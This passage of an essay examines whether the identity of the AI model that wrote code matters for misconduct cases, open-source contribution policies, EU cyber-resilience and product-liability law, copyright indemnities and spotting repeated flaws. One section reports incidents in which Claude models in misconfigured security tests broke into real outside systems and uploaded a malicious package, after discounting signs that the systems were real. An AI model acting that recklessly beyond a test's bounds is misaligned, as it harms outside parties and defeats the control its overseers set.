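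A panel can combine an oral explanation with a detector's flag, as it would any other evidence. Suppose that 90% of honest students can explain their code well, and so can 30% of those who used AI. A good explanation is then three times as probable from an honest student, so it divides the odds of AI use by three. In the class where 30% of students used AI, a flagged student who explains the code well still has a 70% probability of having used it. In the class where 10% did, the probability is 37%. On the balance of probability, the panel would find against the student in the first class but for the same student in the second, only because the rate of AI use differs between the classes.

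Few people would accept that as a fair way to decide a case. If 60% of a class had used AI, a panel using the same reasoning would convict every student in it before looking at their work. The base rate helps a panel decide how far to trust a detector, but a finding against a particular student needs evidence from that student's own drafts, conversations or explanations. In most cases, a panel with such evidence won't need to know which model was involved.

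## Model identity and responsibility for harm

A misconduct panel judges what one student did, but when insecure code harms somebody, several people and companies may share responsibility, including the model's supplier. The model's identity has a different bearing on each of three easily confused questions: what caused the flaw, who had a duty to prevent it, and who has to pay for the damage.

### A login function with no limit on guesses

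Suppose a small company in an EU country buys the student's project and sells it to clinics as a booking app. A developer there asks Claude Code for a new login function. Sonnet 4.5 writes one that works but doesn't limit password attempts. The developer merges it after a quick look, and the company ships the app. An attacker's program guesses the passwords of several hundred patients, reads their appointments and cancels some of them. One patient misses an urgent heart scan and becomes seriously ill.

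To find out how far the model caused the flaw, the company could give Sonnet 4.5 the same prompt 100 times in the same repository, then repeat the test with another model. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 leaves out the limit 60 times and the other model 55 times. A second attempt with Sonnet 4.5 would have had a 40% chance of including the limit, and the other model a 45% chance, so the choice of model hardly mattered. If the other model had left out the limit only twice, switching would have raised the chance to 98%, and it would be fair to call the choice of Sonnet 4.5 a cause of the flaw.

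Even then it would be one cause among several. The developer didn't mention a limit in the prompt or notice that the code lacked one. Nobody had written an automatic test that tries a thousand wrong passwords.

The developer had a duty to check the code before shipping it, whether it came from a model, a colleague or a textbook. But the model's identity can affect how much checking was reasonable, depending on what people knew about that version. If Anthropic had warned customers that Sonnet 4.5 often leaves out login limits, the developer would have had less excuse for not noticing that they were missing here. If Anthropic had known about the problem and said nothing, it would deserve more of the blame.

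The patient wants compensation, but has no contract with Anthropic and has never seen the code. The patient would most naturally claim against the clinic or the company that made the app, and can pursue either without knowing that a model was involved. The model matters later, if the company tries to recover some of the money from the model's provider.

### Who answers for AI-written code in open-source projects

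Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they had to decide early who is responsible for it. The four projects in this table have different rules on AI, but none now uses the model's name to assign responsibility.

| Project | AI-written code | Who answers for it | The model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Accepted | The person who submits it | Once requested, since dropped |
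| Fedora | Accepted | The contributor | Optional |
| Gentoo | Banned in April 2024 | The ban doesn't address this | Makes no difference |
| QEMU, existing ban | Declined if known or suspected | The person who signs off the patch | Makes no difference |
| QEMU, May 2026 proposal | Allowed for limited purposes | The person who signs off the patch | Explicitly unnecessary |

Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug must also try to demonstrate it and test a fix,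 and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

These duties remained in place after the argument over whether contributors should declare AI use. In July 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wanted to keep the tag. In a message in the thread quoted by Carvalho Chehab, he wrote that he could ask a contributor he suspected to add it, and that "if they lie, well, that's on them". On enforcement, another developer in the discussion said that contributors can deny using an LLM even when the signs are obvious, and that there is no definite proof. Linuxiac reports that by October Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) traces the decision to a maintainers' meeting in Prague on 8 October.

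Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes restrictions on particular tools and expects developers to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. He tested this principle himself by posting a set of patches made with Claude Code. According to Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. Reviewers examined the patches and found a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two operations happen at an unlucky moment. Torvalds handed further development to a colleague who knew the problem well. Knowing the model version would have added little, because the reviewers had the code and a person responsible for it.

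Fedora, a Linux distribution, is equally clear about people's responsibility but less strict about identifying the model. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) states that the contributor "is always the author" and is fully accountable for the whole contribution. Contributors must disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution comes unchanged from a tool. The policy's accepted examples of disclosure include both "Assisted-by: ChatGPTv5" and "Assisted-by: generic LLM chatbot". An investigator could learn almost nothing about the model from the second, but the contributor is still fully responsible. Likewise, if an automated system approves a contribution, the person who authorised that system is accountable.

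Gentoo, another distribution, avoided the problem by refusing the code. Its council voted unanimously in April 2024 to forbid any content made with the help of AI language tools (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* gives the reasons as copyright, quality and ethics, which included the energy AI consumes and its effects on workers. On quality, Górny granted that LLMs can help people who know what they are doing, but did not trust every contributor to be one of them. Under Gentoo's ban, as in a course that bans AI, it makes no difference which model a contributor used. The council left open an exception for a tool that raised none of these concerns. If it made one, maintainers would need to know which tool wrote a contribution.

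QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned AI-written code mainly for legal reasons. According to QEMU's code-provenance policy, contributors can't be sure of the copyright and licence status of a model's output, so they can't honestly sign the certificate. In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel* proposed relaxing the ban. Contributors could use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Each AI-assisted patch would carry a line such as "AI-used-for: tests, docs", but contributors would not have to name the model.

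The limits are meant to make mistakes easy to undo. If the project later found that a model had copied somebody's code, it could delete a test or a small fix much more easily than a part of QEMU that everything else depends on. Bonzini would let individual maintainers allow larger contributions. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, replied that if the aim is to limit how much code the project might have to remove, the limit should apply to everyone. Naming the model would help with removal, as it did in the health service's recall. The draft gives up this advantage, though the "AI-used-for: code" line would still narrow the search.

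Bonzini also describes a practical difficulty with holding a person responsible, which is that AI makes a patch less work to write but doesn't make it easier to understand, so a reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter has thought about every line. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, connect the ease of generating code with a growing number of contributions to open-source projects. A person who signs off 40 generated functions in a day is as responsible as one who signs off two, but is much less likely to have found the missing login limit.

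### What EU law requires before anyone is hurt

A project's rules bind only the people who contribute to it. For companies that sell software in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) makes preventing flaws a legal duty. The Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. It generally does not cover an ordinary website, but it does cover the booking app that runs on patients' phones and the server functions that the company built to make the app work.

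The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks, protect the product against unauthorised access, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Breaking the main requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

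A login function that allows unlimited guesses would be hard to reconcile with the duty to prevent unauthorised access. That duty belongs to the app's manufacturer, which couldn't defend itself by showing that Sonnet 4.5 had written the function or that another model would have made the same mistake.

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products sold before the main rules begin. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. It must tell the authorities about the product, the vulnerability and what users can do to protect themselves, but the Act doesn't require it to identify the model that wrote the function.

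The Act treats ready-made components differently from code that a company writes for itself. If the company had installed a login package, it would have had to choose the package with care and report the flaw to its maintainer. The function that Sonnet 4.5 generated is in the company's own source code and has no outside maintainer. Unless the model's provider counts as the manufacturer of a component, the reporting duty does not require the company to tell Anthropic, even if thousands of other customers have received the same flaw.

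Unpaid open-source developers are mostly outside these rules. A company that sells a product containing their code takes on the duties for that product.

### Who pays when software injures someone

The patient's claim for compensation falls under another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. EU countries have until the same date to write the new rules into national law. If a country is late, the patient can't simply rely on the directive against a private company, because directives don't directly bind private parties. The details may also differ between countries, which have some room to decide, for example, whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with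 the knowledge available at the time.

Under the new directive, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The patient has to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. How the flaw got into the code doesn't matter for any of these. A court decides whether the app was as safe as people were entitled to expect, taking cybersecurity requirements into account. The company is fully liable to the patient even though a criminal exploited the flaw, because a third party's actions don't reduce its liability.

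Whether someone can claim under the directive depends more on the kind of damage than on the kind of model that wrote the code. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The patient who missed the heart scan may have a claim. Patients whose appointments the attacker only read do not, because the directive doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone. They would have to rely on data protection law, where the outcome depends mainly on how the clinic and the company handled personal data.

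Proving that software is defective can be hard for someone who has never seen the code, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. This evidence could include test results, commit history or saved conversations with Claude Code, but the order must cover only what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It can also presume a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, so the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can affect compensation.

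The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, which gives the company a reason not to record which model wrote its code. But the company may need that record if it wants the provider to share the cost.

### When a model provider might count as a component maker

The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer included it or allowed others to include it. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

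If the booking app had a chatbot that sent every question to Claude, the model would be part of how the product worked. If the chatbot told a patient to ignore chest pain, the patient would have a fairly good argument that the provider had supplied a defective component. The login function is a much harder case, because the model wrote it once and plays no part in running the app.

A lawyer for the booking company could argue that the function is an intangible item, that Anthropic's model produced it, and that the company integrated it into the app. The directive's definition doesn't require that a human produce a component or that the component have a name and version number. The lawyer could add that it would be strange if a firm that sold the company a finished login package were liable while a firm that generated the same code on request were not.

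Anthropic's lawyer could point to the directive's introductory text, which says that information is not a product and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. Sonnet 4.5 returned source code, and the booking company turned it into working software. On this view, Claude Code is a tool for making products, like a compiler, and the maker of a tool doesn't become a component maker every time somebody uses it. Even if the function counts as a component, a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. Anthropic could argue that the prompt was the instruction and included no request for a limit.

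The tool argument looks stronger for an ordinary coding assistant, whose user can read, test and reject the code, than for a service that builds an entire app for someone who can't program, runs it on its own servers and later updates it. The provider of such a service has far more control over the finished product, and a court might treat the provider as the app's manufacturer.

None of this depends much on the model's version. To seek a contribution, the booking company must show which provider supplied the function and that the function was defective. It can prove the defect by demonstrating the attack. The version becomes relevant if the dispute concerns what the provider knew, such as whether earlier customers had reported that Sonnet 4.5 left out login limits. That question is more likely to arise in a claim based on carelessness, which falls under national law rather than the directive.

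### Indemnities and copyright claims

A contract may determine who pays before anyone reaches these arguments. In 2023 the large AI companies began offering business customers an indemnity against claims that a model's output infringed copyright, meaning that the provider pays for the customer's defence and any damages a court awards. This indemnity doesn't cover the patient's complaint about the missing login limit, which isn't a copyright claim.

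If the owner of an open-source library says the login function copies its code, the booking company may be able to call on an indemnity, depending on how the developer got the function. Microsoft's September 2023 commitment covered paying business users of its Copilot products if they used the built-in filters and other safeguards. GitHub Copilot has a filter that can block suggestions matching public code. OpenAI's "Copyright Shield", announced that November, covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's developer platform, but not the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic offered similar protection in new commercial terms that took effect in January 2024.

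A developer who used a personal account might have no indemnity for code that an employer's account would have covered, even if both accounts gave access to the same model. The same could be true of a developer who had switched off a filter that the indemnity required. If the code came through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the indemnity may be in the cloud company's contract or in separate terms for the model. Indemnities can also exclude claims that arise from the customer's own changes, so the customer may have to show what the code looked like before anyone edited it.

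Even a classifier that recognised Sonnet 4.5 perfectly could not show which account, plan or filter settings were used, because these do not affect the style of the code. The company would need the account log from the relevant date, the settings and terms in force at the time, and the original output.

The owner of the copied library has a different reason to ask which model wrote the code. Similar code isn't proof of copying, and the owner's case is stronger if the library was in the model's training data. This is one of the few legal questions where the exact version can matter a great deal. If the library first appeared in June 2026 and the model version's training data ended in 2025, that version can't have memorised it. A coding agent might still have found the library on the web while working, so the record of the session would matter as well.

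Doe v. GitHub, the best-known lawsuit over Copilot's output, shows how hard it can be to prove that a service copied particular code. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, saying that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the required notices and licence terms. US copyright law forbids removing such notices in some circumstances. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claims based on this rule because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. A claim that the companies had broken open-source licences survived. That September, before the rest of the case went ahead, the judge let the programmers ask a federal appeals court whether the copies have to be identical.

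The programmers sued the companies behind Copilot, and at that stage the argument was about what it had produced. At the time, Copilot used a model from OpenAI. It now offers models from several companies, so a programmer with the same complaint about a recent suggestion might have to find out which model made it before knowing which companies to sue.

Copyright also raises the opposite problem of whether anyone owns AI-written code. LPAR quotes US Copyright Office guidance that applicants can claim protection for their own contributions to a work and should identify the parts that AI generated. The blog argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux came from an LLM, nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's licence in the US, and companies will be free to make closed versions. That goes too far, since people wrote most of the kernel's code before LLMs could have helped, and their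 copyright doesn't disappear when others add to it. The worry is more reasonable for a new file that a model wrote almost entirely. Even there, the owner would need to know which parts people wrote, but not which model wrote the rest.

### How investigators identify the model

When investigators know which model was involved in an incident, they have usually learned its name from a record. In the Moonwell loss described earlier, for example, the pull request listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

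Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes more serious behaviour in four incidents where Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

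Whoever runs a test chooses the model, so nobody would have needed to analyse the package's style to identify Mythos 5. A classifier trained on older models could not have identified Mythos 5 from style anyway. A security researcher who found the package would not have needed to know which model wrote it, because a repository should remove a malicious package whoever made it.

The model's identity mattered to Anthropic because it had to determine what had gone wrong. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. An investigator can't reach such conclusions from a package because they depend on what the model was told, what it saw and what it did next, which only the test records contain.

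The three questions about the login function have different answers here. The misconfiguration and the model's recklessness both contributed to the harm, since a more cautious model might have stopped when it saw signs of a real system. The people who set up the test had the duty to keep it isolated. Who should pay for cleaning up an affected system depends on the law and any contracts, but an outside victim has little reason to care which version of Claude broke in. Knowing the version is most useful for deciding which model needs further training or tighter restrictions.

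The known cases are mostly those in which someone kept a record, so they can't show how well investigators do without one. If a developer had removed the co-author line before the Moonwell change was merged, journalists might have reported an ordinary programming error, and nobody would have counted it as an AI incident.

A style-based attribution could still give an investigator a lead. If a classifier identified Claude as the likely source of an unlabelled function, the booking company could search its Anthropic accounts first. Finding the function in a saved session would prove where it came from. If the company treated the classifier's output as proof, it might send its claim to the wrong provider, particularly if someone had imitated another model's style.

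### Faults that no single user can see

Everyone in these disputes already has somebody to hold responsible. The best reason to think the model's identity still matters is that some faults are invisible to any one user.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each use the same model version to write ten login functions. The version leaves a subtle flaw in 2% of them, while other models and human programmers leave it in 0.5%. Each company finds every flaw in its own code. The chance that a company sees the flaw at least twice is

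1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 0.016

so about 984 of the 1,000 companies will see it once or not at all. Each will probably conclude that it was an isolated mistake and that a developer should have been more careful. Across all 1,000 companies, though, the version has written 10,000 login functions and 200 contain the flaw, compared with the 50 that one would expect from other authors. Someone who could see all the reports, and knew which version had written each function, would quickly notice that something was wrong with the version.

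Holding only the developers responsible would lead to 200 separate corrections and leave the cause in place. The provider could address the cause once, by retraining the model or warning every customer who used the version. It also profits from all 10,000 functions, while each developer gains from ten. These are good reasons to expect a provider to collect reports of flaws, investigate patterns and publish its findings on each version.

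For this argument to work, an investigator has to know which version wrote each flaw and, as with counts of CVEs, how much code that version wrote. Companies would have to share details of their security flaws, which many would rather keep private. If only one flaw in ten becomes known, the 200 shrink to 20. That is still well above the five expected from other authors, but a pattern in a less common kind of code could easily go unnoticed.

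A provider can find many flaws more simply, without labels in customers' repositories, by asking its own model for 10,000 login functions, for example, and testing them before any customer is affected. Labels become necessary for faults that such tests miss, such as those that appear only in large, old projects or after a long session with an agent. A provider that relies on its customers to find these faults needs to know which model version was involved, and a customer who recorded only "LLM" can't provide that information.

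### Blaming the model

Many developers dislike naming the model because it may give careless people an excuse. A developer who writes "Claude wrote that function" is telling the truth, but may also be implying that someone else is responsible for any flaw in it. The model can't apologise, pay damages or lose its job, so there may be no one left to hold responsible.

Torvalds joked about this temptation in September 2026, when a test version of Linux 7.3 turned out unusually large. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called AI an easy thing to blame, and points out that the kernel already had a tag that could help show whether AI was responsible. Too few developers used the tag for the answer to be very reliable, but a well-kept record would have allowed people to check the claim. Such records can expose false excuses. If the clinic's student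 blamed Sonnet 4.5 for the insecure database command, the saved session would show that the student had rewritten it.

People can also shift blame by ignoring the model's role. A company that pushes its developers to accept hundreds of generated functions a week, then disciplines a developer for missing a flaw, is blaming the person with the least control over the arrangement. A provider may also welcome a rule that the user is always responsible, because it draws attention away from a fault that the provider's model repeats for thousands of customers.

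The objection is therefore much stronger against replacing a person's name with the model's than against recording both. Under Fedora's policy, a contributor who writes "Assisted-by: ChatGPTv5" remains the author of every line, and anyone looking for a pattern in that model's mistakes can search for its name.
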